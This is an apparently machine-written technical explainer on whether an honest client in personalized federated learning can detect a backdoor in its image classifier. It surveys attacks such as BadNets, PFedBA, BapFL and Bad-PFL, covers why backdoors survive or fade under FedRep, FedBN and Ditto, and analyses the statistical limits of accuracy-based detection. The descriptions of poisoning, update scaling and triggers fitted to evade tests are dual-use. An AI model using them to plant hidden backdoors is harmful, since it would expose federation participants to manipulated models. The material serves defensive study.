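# Can a client in personalized federated learning detect a backdoor in its own model?

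## Federated learning, personalized models and backdoors

Federated learning trains a shared machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. The participants, called clients, may be phones, cars or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes in the model's parameters to a central server, which averages them into a new shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed the method for mobile phones, whose photographs and typed messages make good training data but are often too private to upload. In personalized federated learning, each client also adapts the shared model to its own data and uses the adapted version.

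Nobody checks how a client trains, so a malicious client can plant a backdoor, which makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a secret pattern and behave normally otherwise. Some backdoors survive personalization, and an honest client then relies on a model that the attacker can manipulate. How much the honest client could discover by testing its model depends on what the server sends, what the client changes and what the client knows.

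### One round of federated averaging

The usual training procedure, federated averaging, repeats the same round hundreds or thousands of times.

1. The server picks a random group of clients, $S_t$, and sends them the current global model, whose parameters are $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ makes one or more passes over its own $n_k$ training examples. After every small batch it shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error, a process called stochastic gradient descent. It ends with a changed copy, $w_{t+1}^k$.
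3. The client sends this copy, or its difference from $w_t$, back to the server.
4. The server averages the copies, giving more weight to clients with more data.

Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, weight the average over the clients chosen in that round. For whole models this comes to

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{\sum_{j\in S_t}n_j}\,w_{t+1}^k .$$

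If ten clients take part and each holds 500 images, each client's copy of the model has a weight of one tenth in the average. Over many rounds, the procedure searches for a single set of parameters $w$ that minimises $\sum_k (n_k/n)F_k(w)$, where $F_k$ is the average error on client $k$'s data, $n_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total across all clients.

### Uneven data and the limits of one model

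Client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each client's share could be a random sample of all the examples. A client's error $F_k$ then matches the overall error on average. According to McMahan and colleagues, $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall error when the data are non-IID.

Data can be uneven in more than one way. Several hospitals may treat much the same mix of cancers but use scanners that differ in intensity and contrast, an example from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *FedBN*. In other federations the mix of classes differs, and this is the kind of unevenness that experiments most often simulate. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, did so by drawing each client's class shares $q$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution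 over possible mixes:

$$q\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p).$$

Here $p$ is the overall class mix, and the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ sets how closely clients follow it. As $\alpha$ approaches infinity, every client gets the overall mix, and as it approaches zero, each client gets a single class. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) still describes splitting data this way as common practice and treats $\alpha = 0.5$ as severely uneven.

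Actual counts give a better feel for the number. Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bad-PFL*, divided CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients. Three of their clients, each with 500 training images, looked like this:

| Dirichlet parameter | Airplane | Automobile | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
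| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 71 | 414 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 41 | 292 | 22 | 14 | 10 | 50 | 2 | 11 | 17 | 41 |
| 5 | 27 | 75 | 43 | 63 | 34 | 31 | 104 | 40 | 54 | 29 |

The middle row belongs to a client numbered 3, which has 292 automobiles and only two frogs. It will serve as the running example.

One way uneven data hurt a single shared model is by making it harder to train. On CIFAR-10, Hsu and colleagues found that plain federated averaging reached only 30.1% accuracy in the most skewed settings, compared with 86.0% for a model trained centrally. Carrying part of earlier updates forward at the server raised accuracy from 30.1% to 76.9%, so better optimisation repairs much of this damage.

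It cannot repair a conflict between what different clients need. Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, worked this out for a simple linear model in which $n$ clients share a representation $B^*$ (a common way of summarising inputs) but each has its own correct rule $w_i^*$ for turning the summary into an answer. The best single model ends up using the average rule $\bar w^*$, and its remaining error is

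$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|B^*(\bar w^*-w_i^*)\right\|^2 .$$

This is the spread of the clients' rules around their mean. More training data does not shrink it.

### Full sharing and partial sharing

Personalization gives each client its own parameters while still letting it benefit from the other clients' training. Under full sharing, the server averages every layer of the network, and each client then adapts the whole network. In the simplest version, called fine-tuning, the client takes the global model after federated training ends and trains it a little longer on its own examples.

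Ditto, from Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, keeps two models on each client. One takes part in federated averaging as usual. The other, $v_k$, stays at home and minimises

$$F_k(v_k)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\left\|v_k-w^*\right\|^2 ,$$

where $w^*$ is the best global model. The first term rewards accuracy on the client's own data and the second charges a penalty for distance from the global model. With $\lambda=0$ the client trains alone; as $\lambda$ grows without limit it ends up with the global model. In practice the client does not wait for $w^*$. At each local step it moves $v_k$ by $-\eta(\nabla F_k(v_k)+\lambda(v_k-w_t))$, with $\eta$ the step size, so the latest global model keeps pulling on the personal one. Li and colleagues also offered Ditto as protection against malicious clients, but they measured robustness by average test accuracy on honest devices, and a well-made backdoor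 hardly changes that number.

Under partial sharing, some layers never leave the client. The clients jointly minimise the average loss of $f(\theta^s,\theta_i^p;x)$ over their data, where $\theta^s$ are the shared parameters and $\theta_i^p$ are client $i$'s private ones. Two methods recur in the backdoor literature, and they differ in which layers stay private.

FedRep, the method of Collins and colleagues, splits the network into a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns an image into a short list of numbers, and a classification head $h_i$, which turns those numbers into a label. Its objective is

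$$\min_{\phi}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{h_i}f_i(h_i\circ\phi),$$

with $f_i$ the error on client $i$'s data. In each round the client first trains its head while holding the extractor fixed, then trains the extractor while holding the head fixed, and sends back only the extractor.

FedBN keeps the batch normalization layers private instead. These layers normalize the signals passing through the network, using running averages of the signals' mean and variance, and then apply a learned scale and shift. They can compensate for a difference such as one scanner's higher contrast. The server averages all the other layers, including the classification head.

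### A backdoor in an image classifier

In *BadNets*, an early demonstration of a backdoor, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier that labeled stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a special sticker on them. They required the backdoored model to keep its accuracy on images without the sticker, since a user would check it on held-out images before accepting it.

The same attack carries over to Client 3. Suppose that another client in its federation is malicious and wants marked images to come out as "frog". It pastes a 3×3-pixel pattern into the bottom right corner of some of its training photographs, relabels those photographs "frog" and trains on the mixture. In the form that Fan and colleagues use, it minimises

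$$(1-\rho)\,L(f(x),y)+\rho\,L(f(T(x)),y_t),$$

where $L$ is the classification loss, $y$ is the true label, $T(x)$ is the image with the pattern added, $y_t$ is "frog" and $\rho$ is the weight on the backdoor task. The malicious client sends the result to the server like any other update. If the attack succeeds, Client 3's personalized model labels a photograph of a truck "truck", and labels the same photograph with the corner pattern "frog".

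The corner pattern is the trigger and "frog" is the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target class. Qin and colleagues measured 78.1% clean accuracy and an 89.2% attack success rate for a federated model without personalization, using this kind of corner patch.

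A clean model scores above zero on the second measure because it sometimes picks the target class by mistake. In *Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024), unattacked models scored 6.6% on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning. Lyu and colleagues also average the rate over honest clients' personalized models. An average of 60% could mean that every client is moderately vulnerable, or that some are highly vulnerable and others nearly safe, and a client testing its own model needs to know which.

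Triggers need not be patches. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) uses features that occur naturally in a scene, such as a car's purple paint or racing stripe, so an unaltered photograph can set off the backdoor. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses an image-editing model to make people in photographs appear to wear black sunglasses. Fan and colleagues use faint noise that they compute separately for each image. A client that looks only for a small fixed pattern may therefore miss other kinds of attack.

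### What the attacker controls

The attacker in this literature controls one or a few clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues let it choose those clients' training data, change their training procedure, edit the finished parameters before sending them and vary its approach from round to round. The attacker does not control how the server combines updates, and it cannot interfere with an honest client's data or training. Lyu and colleagues also assume that it cannot interfere with the honest client's personalization step. Qin and colleagues study a weaker attacker, a single client among 100 that can alter only its own dataset.

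A small share of malicious clients can be enough to plant a backdoor because the server averages the clients' updates without verifying them. If ten clients have equal weight, an attacker can multiply its change by ten to cancel the effect of averaging, and the new global model will be close to the attacker's own as long as the honest clients' changes are small. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only eight malicious ones to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor task. Many designs also prevent the server from inspecting individual updates, because these can leak private data. They use secure aggregation, a cryptographic procedure that reveals only the combined update.

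Threat models differ in what the attacker knows about the defence. Lyu and colleagues assume the attacker knows nothing about the tests other parties run, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues also build an attacker that trains its model to evade a detector. A test that catches the first kind of attacker may miss the second.

### What the honest client has to work with

Client 3 has the model it receives from the server, its own personalized model, a few hundred labelled examples and any inputs it receives later in use. It can read every parameter of both models and run them as often as its hardware allows. It does not know the trigger or the target class, and it cannot see other clients' data. It also lacks an accurate model that it knows to be clean. A network it trained alone on 500 images would be free of other people's backdoors but probably poor at the task.

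Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, give the client's problem a precise form. One of two hypotheses is true: the training data were clean, or an attacker replaced some fraction of them. The detector sees the trained parameters and a small set of clean examples, and must say which hypothesis holds. Its detection rate is the share of backdoored models that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags wrongly. Pichler and colleagues give both hypotheses equal probability, so the overall chance of error is

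$$R=\tfrac12\big[(1-\text{detection rate})+\text{false positive rate}\big].$$

A detector that flags every model catches every backdoor but still has $R=\tfrac12$, no better than random guessing. Most tests flag a model when its score passes a threshold, and moving the threshold to catch more backdoors also flags more clean models. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, yet Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all published defences report results only on backdoored models.

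When backdoors are rare, most alarms can be false even if the test is fairly accurate. Suppose that one model in twenty carries a backdoor and that a test has a 90% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate. Among 1,000 models, the test flags 45 of the 50 bad ones and 95 of the 950 good ones, so about two alarms in three are false. False alarms also accumulate with repeated testing. In a federation that runs for 1,000 rounds and picks a tenth of its clients each time, Client 3 receives about a hundred successive models. If all of them were clean and it tested each one, it should expect about ten false alarms. The formal problem is also easier than Client 3's in one respect, because it assumes that the detector's clean examples come from the same distribution as the clean training data, and uneven client data break that assumption.

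Detecting a backdoor is a different task from removing one, which means altering a model so that the backdoor no longer works. A client can attempt removal without deciding whether its model has a backdoor. The measures of success are the drop in attack success rate and the clean accuracy that remains. Fan and colleagues evaluate three client-side defences this way. All three retrain the model, so the results are about removal and include no detection rate or false positive rate.

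A client can test three things: the received model, the personalized model and the inputs it receives during use. Under full sharing, the received model is a complete classifier, which the client can examine before adapting it. Under FedRep, it is only a feature extractor and cannot label an image until the client attaches its own head. A backdoor in the received model may also fade during personalization, so an alarm there does not prove that the personalized model is unsafe. Under either form of sharing, testing the personalized model directly addresses whether the client's own model has a backdoor. Screening inputs is narrower, since it checks only whether a particular image carries a trigger. It can succeed only once the attacker has begun to use the backdoor, but by then the client may have an example of the trigger, which it lacked during training.

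## Why some backdoors survive personalization

When Client 3 personalizes the model, it trains on its own 500 photographs, none of which contains the attacker's corner pattern. This training can leave the backdoor intact, weaken it, or disconnect it from the model's answers, so a test of the personalized model can find only what remains of the backdoor.

### Full and partial sharing compared

Qin and colleagues ran 600 experiments, testing four attacks against six personalization methods. The first attack used the corner patch, the second blended a faint Hello Kitty picture into the whole image, the third overlaid a wave pattern, and the fourth gave false labels to unusual photographs, such as those of Southwest Airlines planes. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each client holds one person's writing. A single attacker took part in every tenth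 round. In the three pattern attacks, it added the pattern to half of its own images, or about 0.55% of all the CIFAR-10 training images.

That was enough for the backdoor to survive under full sharing. With ResNet-18, the larger of the two networks, the blended picture had an attack success rate of 97.5% without personalization and 95.6% under Ditto. Qin and colleagues concluded that pFedMe, a full-sharing method that also penalises distance from the global model, was vulnerable too. It looked like an exception at first, but its attack success rate rose by 15% when clients made six passes over their data in each round instead of three.

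Methods that share only part of the model resisted backdoors much better than methods that share all of it. FedRep, which keeps each client's classification head private, kept the success rate of the blended-image attack below 20% and that of the other three attacks below 10%. FedBN, which keeps the normalization layers private, kept all four attacks below 20% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

Qin and colleagues attributed the difference to the degree of personalization, but their follow-up tests suggest that the choice of private parameters and how much these differ between clients matter more. Making Ditto's tie to the global model ten times weaker lowered attack success only slightly and slowed training. In FedBN, keeping only the learned scale and shift private resisted the blended picture even better than keeping the whole layer private. When only the running averages were private, attack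 success rose to 90% on ResNet-18. FedBN's protection on that network also disappeared when every client had the same mix of classes, presumably because the private layers were then nearly identical.

### A weak pull towards the global model

Fan and colleagues used stronger attackers, ten among 100 clients, and looked for the point at which older attacks fail. One of these attacks, Neurotoxin, hides the backdoor in parameters that training usually changes little. Another, PGD, limits how far the attacker's model strays from the global one. Fan and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 under three full-sharing methods that pull each personalized model towards the global model, and then changed the pull. The average attack success rates were:

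| Attack | Global model | Personalized, usual pull | Personalized, no pull | Personalized, weighted pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 93.1% | 72.7% | 11.7% | 90.9% |
| PGD | 93.0% | 75.7% | 10.9% | 90.0% |

Without the pull, attack success was close to 10%, the rate expected from random guessing among ten classes. The personalized model therefore acquires the backdoor through the pull. The usual pull transmits the backdoor incompletely because it is equally strong on all parameters, so the client's own data can move the ones the backdoor depends on. In the weighted version, Fan and colleagues pulled harder on the parameters to which the model's error on triggered images was most sensitive, and this restored nearly all of the lost attack success.

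An attacker cannot alter honest clients' training in this way, but the experiment shows that a backdoor can be almost fully effective in the global model yet noticeably weaker in the model Client 3 uses. A client that fine-tunes the global model instead starts with the whole backdoor and has to remove it through training.

### Dormant backdoors in private layers

Under FedRep, the attacker can alter Client 3's feature extractor but not its head. Qin and colleagues checked whether the extractor had learned the trigger. They ran training images from the attacker and four honest clients through the shared extractor and plotted the features in two dimensions. Most of the triggered images fell into a single cluster regardless of what they depicted, which showed that the extractor had learned to recognise the trigger.

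The attacker's head assigns that cluster to "frog". Client 3's head was trained only on clean photographs and has not learned this rule, so it may still classify a truck with the corner pattern as "truck". In that case the backdoor is dormant, because the shared layers respond to the trigger but the private layers do not map that response to "frog". Qin and colleagues used this observation to design a removal method in which each client trains a fresh head.

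Fan and colleagues tried to reactivate dormant backdoors. They froze the shared layers and tuned only the private ones on a mixture of clean and triggered images for 15 steps, about one pass over a client's data. Neurotoxin's success rate rose from 28.4% to 98.7% under FedRep and from 59.5% to 96.9% under FedBN.

Those 15 steps might have planted a new backdoor instead of reactivating an old one. As a control, Fan and colleagues trained models without any attack, tuned their private layers and measured 10.5% under FedRep and 10.7% under FedBN. These results would rule out a new backdoor only if the control tuning included triggered images. In the main text, they describe it as similar to the first tuning, including the triggered images, but in the appendix they say they used only clean data. The cluster that Qin and colleagues found is separate evidence that the shared layers already contain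 the trigger.

A dormant backdoor makes it harder to decide what a test should detect. Client 3's model may classify most triggered images correctly while its extractor still singles them out. The model would then pass a test of its answers, correctly for the moment, but testing the extractor might reveal a backdoor that the attacker cannot yet use. That warning would still be useful, because a batch of triggered and mislabelled photographs in Client 3's own training data could activate the backdoor within one pass.

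Private heads do not always keep a backdoor dormant. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports a test of FedRep on aircraft-engine data with one attacker and three honest clients. Over five runs, attack success on the honest clients' models was on average within two percentage points of success on the attacker's own. The runs varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for FedRep's attack success ranged from 23.5% to above 100%, so the experiment gives little idea of how often the attack would work, but it counts against any general rule that a private head blocks backdoors. The models in this test estimate the probability of a fault, so the clients' heads may differ less than heads that sort photographs into ten classes.

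### Forgetting during clean training

Training on clean data can also overwrite a backdoor, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. This can happen in the global model when many rounds pass without a malicious client. Fan and colleagues compared ten malicious clients with one, which the server would pick about once in ten rounds. For Neurotoxin under FedBN, having one malicious client instead of ten cut attack success from 92.1% to 68.4% when all clients had the same mix of classes, and by nearly 50 points when the mix differed between clients. Fan and colleagues explain that when the mix is the same, a backdoored model already fits the honest clients' data, so their training barely changes it, whereas when the mix differs, their training changes it more.

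Forgetting can continue on the client's own device after federated training ends. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the personalized models on clean local data and measured attack success as they went:

| Attack and method | Before | 15 steps | 30 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin, FedBN | 59.5% | 40.0% | 32.1% | 18.4% |
| Neurotoxin, FedRep | 28.4% | 22.0% | 17.2% | 16.2% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Qin and colleagues, who found attack success unchanged after up to 50 passes of fine-tuning, whereas 45 steps is only about three passes. They suggest that a single client has too few clean examples to cleanse a model, and that backdoors planted with very few poisoned images are hard to remove by fine-tuning.

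The experiments also differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Qin and colleagues started from a fully shared model in which the blended-picture backdoor worked well, whereas in Fan and colleagues' models, private layers had already weakened the backdoors before fine-tuning. Qin and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of the rate in Fan and colleagues' local training, so each step changed the model less. Neither team isolated the cause. Client 3 cannot assume that even long local training has removed a backdoor from its model.

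### Attacks that survive, grouped by the trace they leave

Several later attacks get past these obstacles. A client that wants to detect them can usefully group them by what the model had to learn for the attack to work.

Some attacks still teach the model an artificial pattern that is unrelated to the ordinary task. *BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trains only the shared layers on triggered images, using noisy copies of the attacker's head to stand in for other clients' heads. This is meant to give a triggered truck features so close to a real frog's that any client's head will classify it as a frog. With private heads, the attack succeeded 94.2% of the time on MNIST (handwritten digits), compared with 14.4% for simply poisoning the attacker's data. It succeeded 80.9% of the time on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and 58.9% on CIFAR-10.

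BapFL works less well when clients' heads differ more. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 68.3% with a Dirichlet parameter of 3 and 18.3% with a parameter of 0.1, where most clients hold only a few classes. A private head therefore still gives real protection against this attack when data are very uneven. Client 3, which has only two frog images, may be a poor target for an attacker who wants its model to predict "frog", because its head has had little chance to learn which features indicate a frog.

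*DCInject* (Birhan, Wesego and colleagues, 2026) alters the whole image by substituting random noise for part of the frequency component that sets its overall brightness. Under FedBN, the attack succeeded 96.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, 99.4% on SVHN (house numbers) and 100% on GTSRB (traffic signs). On CIFAR-10, the success rate stayed above 95% however unevenly the classes were spread.

The frequency trick may contribute little to the attack's success. In the same experiments, an ordinary BadNets attack reached a 94.9% success rate on CIFAR-10, although Qin and colleagues had found that FedBN held such attacks below 20%. The most obvious explanation is that Birhan and colleagues had ten malicious clients among 100, while Qin and colleagues had one. Ye and colleagues, with two malicious clients among 50, also found that FedBN offered negligible defence. The resistance Qin and colleagues reported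 seems to hold only against a weak attacker.

A second approach, used in Lyu and colleagues' PFedBA attack, is to adjust the trigger until training on triggered images changes the model in nearly the same direction as training on ordinary ones. An honest client's training on clean data then tends to preserve the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, PFedBA succeeded 98.7% of the time after fine-tuning and 99.4% under FedRep. On Fashion-MNIST, it succeeded 93.3% of the time under FedRep.

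Lyu and colleagues also ran five older attacks, whose success rates ranged from 11.3% to 73.7% under FedRep on CIFAR-10. Four of the five succeeded more often under FedRep than after ordinary fine-tuning, so the advantage of partial sharing is less consistent than the 2023 comparison suggested. Their FedBN results are harder to use because, for four of the six attacks, clean accuracy and attack success both match the fine-tuning results to the last decimal, which is unexpected for two different methods.

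The third kind of attack exploits features of the target class that models also learn from clean data. Bad-PFL, from Fan and colleagues, adds faint noise that makes an image resemble the target class in the model's features while obscuring its true class. To check that the noise carries real class features, they trained a network from scratch with the target class's images corrupted. Accuracy on that class fell from 80.3% to 6.7%, then recovered to 39.1% when they added the generated features to the corrupted images.

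To recognise frogs, a client's model has to learn what they look like, so further training is unlikely to remove the features that Bad-PFL uses. After 45 steps of fine-tuning, Bad-PFL's success had fallen only from 82.2% to 80.1% under FedBN, and from 98.0% to 97.0% under FedRep. Having few frog photographs may not protect Client 3 from this attack, because its shared layers also learn about frogs from other clients' photographs. Under FedRep, attack success was below 90% for only two clients. Because a clean model would learn many of the same features, it is debatable whether Bad-PFL plants a backdoor at all or mostly exploits an existing weakness.

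The rates on CIFAR-10, all with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, compare as follows:

| Attack | What the model learns | Full sharing | Private normalization layers | Private head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BapFL | An artificial pattern | not tested | not tested | 58.9% |
| DCInject | An artificial pattern | not tested | 96.8% | not tested |
| PFedBA | A pattern fitted to the main task | 98.7% (fine-tuning) | 98.7% | 99.4% |
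| Bad-PFL | Features of the target class | 94.1% (Ditto) | 82.2% | 98.0% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. BapFL used two malicious clients out of 50, both active in every round once the attack began, while the other attacks used ten out of 100.

### Persistence and resemblance to a clean model

Personalization trains the model on clean data, which tends to keep whatever helps with the client's ordinary task and erode the rest. If a backdoor survives because clean training supports it, the backdoored model should also look much like a clean model. Most backdoor tests check for differences from a clean model, so the backdoors that survive best would be the hardest to detect.

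Lyu and colleagues argue that PFedBA's backdoor persists and defences miss it because fitting the trigger to the main task keeps the model's decision boundaries, the borders between its classes, close to those of a clean model. Bad-PFL takes this idea further. Among the four attacks that Fan and colleagues examined with Neural Cleanse, a test that tries to reconstruct the trigger, Bad-PFL scored closest to normal.

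This is a hypothesis, and some evidence points against it. The BadNets attack that reached 94.9% under FedBN was not fitted to anything. It probably survived because many malicious clients kept reinforcing it, and such a backdoor could be both persistent and conspicuous. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) recommends the opposite of PFedBA's strategy. It argues that honest updates dilute a backdoor that is closely tied to the main task, and reports good results from separating the two as far as possible, so that honest training barely changes the backdoor. That work concerns ordinary federated learning, where the backdoor has to survive averaging but not each client's adaptation.

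Checking the hypothesis requires measuring how often the attack still succeeds on personalized models and how often a test flags those same models at a fixed false positive rate. If the hypothesis is right, the test should detect artificial patterns most often, fitted patterns less often, and natural features least often, even where all three attacks succeed equally often. Evidence against it would be a backdoor that survives personalization in nearly every client but that a test with a low false positive rate still detects.

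## Checking accuracy on the client's own data

Client 3's simplest test is to keep 100 of its 500 photographs out of training and count how many the personalized model labels correctly. In Gu and colleagues' formal version of the rule, a user accepts a model $f$ only if its accuracy on a private validation set $D$ reaches a target $a^*$.

The target accuracy may come from experience with the task, from an agreement with whoever trained the model, or from the accuracy of a simpler model that the client trained alone. Checking against this target catches crude poisoning that makes a model fail on a whole class of ordinary inputs, but a backdoor attacker trains the model to meet the target on such inputs.

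### Why a backdoored model passes

Two models could give identical outputs except on images with the corner pattern, which one of them labels "frog". If none of Client 3's 100 photographs contains the pattern, both models get the same accuracy. Their average loss and errors per class are also the same, because these too depend only on the model's outputs for those photographs. More photographs help only if some contain the trigger. When a share $p$ of ordinary inputs contains it, the two models' accuracies differ by at most $p$, however reliably the attack works. For a pattern that appears only when the attacker draws it, $p$ is zero.

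Real attacks are less tidy. The same parameters handle ordinary and triggered images, so learning the trigger can disturb other answers. Lyu and colleagues measured both effects for their PFedBA attack:

| Data and method | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, PFedBA | Attack success, no attack | Attack success, PFedBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | 90.3% | 90.0% | 6.6% | 98.7% |
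| CIFAR-10, Ditto | 91.9% | 91.7% | 8.3% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, FedRep | 92.2% | 92.3% | 7.2% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), fine-tuning | 77.7% | 76.9% | 1.1% | 100% |

With fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, attack success rose by 92 points while clean accuracy fell by 0.3 points. Under FedRep, clean accuracy rose slightly. Lyu and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.6% to 5%, so a drop of 0.3 points is within ordinary variation.

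Clumsier attacks can noticeably lower accuracy on clean data. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied the malicious updates by 20 to overpower the average, clean accuracy after fine-tuning fell to 84.4% on CIFAR-10 and 63.5% on CIFAR-100. Fan and colleagues found that under plain federated averaging, accuracy was only 68.0% with a similar attack, compared with about 79% with six other attacks. Under FedBN, however, accuracy was as high with this attack as with the other six.

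An attacker can avoid most of this damage by training on enough ordinary data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put 20 backdoor images in each batch of 64 and filled the rest with correctly labelled ones, which left accuracy on the main task unaffected. They needed 20,000 ordinary images when the trigger was a pixel pattern. With fewer, the model labelled most inputs "bird", which even a small validation set would expose.

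Clients also use validation scores to decide which round's model to keep, and this can lead them to keep a backdoored one. In the FedRep experiment in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, the best validation score came at rounds 11 and 21 in two of the five runs, and attack success on honest clients was 60% or less. In the other three runs, the best score came after round 35, when the poisoning had taken effect, and attack success was between 60% and 100%.

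### How many examples the test needs

With 100 held-out photographs and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/100}=0.03$, or three percentage points. A good model could easily score 85% or 95%. A drop of 0.3 points is less than one photograph in the set.

Suppose that Client 3 did have a clean model to compare with and tested each model on a separate sample of $n$ photographs. If both have accuracy near $a$, the difference between their scores has a variance of about $2a(1-a)/n$. Suppose also that the client wants to flag a true drop of size $d$ 80% of the time, while flagging equally accurate models only 5% of the time. The drop must then be $1.645+0.842$ standard errors, where the two numbers are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. Solving for $n$ gives

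$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 2a(1-a)}{d^2}=\frac{6.18\times0.18}{0.003^2}\approx124{,}000$$

photographs in each sample. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 in total. With 100 photographs in each sample, the test would detect the 0.3-point drop about 6% of the time, barely more often than it raises a false alarm. It could reliably detect only drops of more than ten points, so it would miss even the clumsy attack on CIFAR-10 more often than not.

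Running both models on the same photographs is more efficient. Some photographs are simply hard, and pairing removes the luck of which ones fall into which sample. Only the photographs that exactly one model gets right then matter. Let $b$ be the share that the older model gets right and the newer one gets wrong, and let $c$ be the share for which the reverse holds. The drop in accuracy is $d=b-c$, and the variance of its estimate is $(b+c-d^2)/n$, so

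$$n\approx\frac{6.18\,(b+c-d^2)}{d^2}.$$

For a drop of 0.3 points, the number depends heavily on how often the two models differ:

| Photographs that exactly one model gets right ($b+c$) | Photographs needed |
|---|---|
| 18% (errors unrelated) | 124,000 |
| 10% | 69,000 |
| 5% | 34,000 |
| 2% | 14,000 |
| 0.3% (every change is a new error) | 2,100 |

Even the best case requires about 20 times as many photographs as Client 3 has held out. It also requires two models that are almost identical apart from the backdoor, but honest training also changes some of a model's answers. Neither model can have been trained on the test photographs, since that would inflate its score. And the comparison can show only that one model is less accurate, which can happen for many reasons other than a backdoor.

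### Changes in the pattern of errors

A small overall drop can hide a larger one in a single class. If ten classes are equally common and the whole 0.3-point loss falls on one of them, accuracy on that class drops by three points. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, built a test on this idea. For each class $y$, a validator computes two shares of its dataset: images of class $y$ that the model mislabels, and images of other classes that the model wrongly labels $y$. It then subtracts the new model's shares from the previous model's:

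$$v^s_y=\mathrm{err}_D(f)^{y\to *}-\mathrm{err}_D(f')^{y\to *},\qquad v^t_y=\mathrm{err}_D(f)^{*\to y}-\mathrm{err}_D(f')^{*\to y}.$$

With ten classes, this describes each step from one global model to the next by 20 numbers. The validator computes them for a run of earlier steps and uses the local outlier factor to check whether the newest step is an outlier. This factor compares a point's distance from its nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own. The validator raises an alarm when the newest step's factor exceeds the average for recently accepted models.

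In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attack made the model label cars in front of striped walls as "bird". No validator held such images, so the test could detect the attack only through its side effects on other images. Cars by striped walls look much like other cars, so training the model to treat them differently can cause errors on ordinary cars or make it label more images as "bird". The attack was also abrupt, with a single client replacing the global model in one round after accuracy had passed 90%.

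When the server validated updates alone, using 1% of the data (about as much as one client holds), it caught every attack by looking back over 20 models, but it also flagged 13.6% of clean updates. Looking back over 30 models cut the false positive rate to 2.1%, but the server missed 40% of attacks. An attacker who ran the same test on its own data and submitted only models that passed got past the server a third of the time. Andreina and colleagues therefore have several clients vote.

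They say the method is tailored to backdoors triggered by natural features and expect other kinds to need other tests. A corner patch resembles nothing in the ordinary images, so a model can learn it with little effect on any class. PFedBA goes further by choosing a trigger that requires little change to the model. On Fashion-MNIST with fine-tuning, Lyu and colleagues measured how far each attacker's model moved from the clean global one. The distance was 0.51 for PFedBA, 1.06 for plain poisoning and 21.22 for the attack that multiplies its updates. They don't report errors per class, so PFedBA might still disturb one class without much affecting the total. A backdoor that builds up over many rounds would also be harder to catch this way, because no single round has to cause a noticeable change.

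### Choosing a model to compare with

A test that looks for changes in a model's errors needs a trustworthy earlier model for comparison. Andreina and colleagues use recent global models, which change only gradually under honest updates once training has settled. Early in training, an honest update can change the errors sharply and cause a false alarm, so when they trained from scratch, they waited about 500 rounds before starting the test.

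Under full sharing, Client 3 could apply the same test to the global models it receives. But the server picks it only about once in ten rounds, so successive models it receives would be about ten rounds apart and would differ for many reasons unrelated to a backdoor. In BaFFLe, the server sends the client the models it missed, about 200 megabytes for 20 models. Even then, an alarm would apply to the global model, not the personalized one.

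Comparing the received model with the personalized one does not solve this, because adaptation changes the errors too. More than half of Client 3's images are automobiles, so training on them should reduce errors on automobiles and may increase errors on rarer classes, much as an attack might. Adaptation can also change accuracy by far more than the 0.3-point gap. When Fan and colleagues fine-tuned FedBN models carrying the Neurotoxin backdoor for 15 steps on clean data, accuracy rose from 81.1% to 82.6%, five times that gap, while attack success fell.

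For a fairer comparison, the client could personalize two successive received models identically, using the same training photographs in the same order, and then compare their errors on the same held-out set. Under FedRep, the client would train a new head on each feature extractor. This removes much of the effect of adaptation, but it works only if the earlier model is clean. If the attacker has been active for 100 rounds, both models may contain the backdoor, and their errors may hardly differ.

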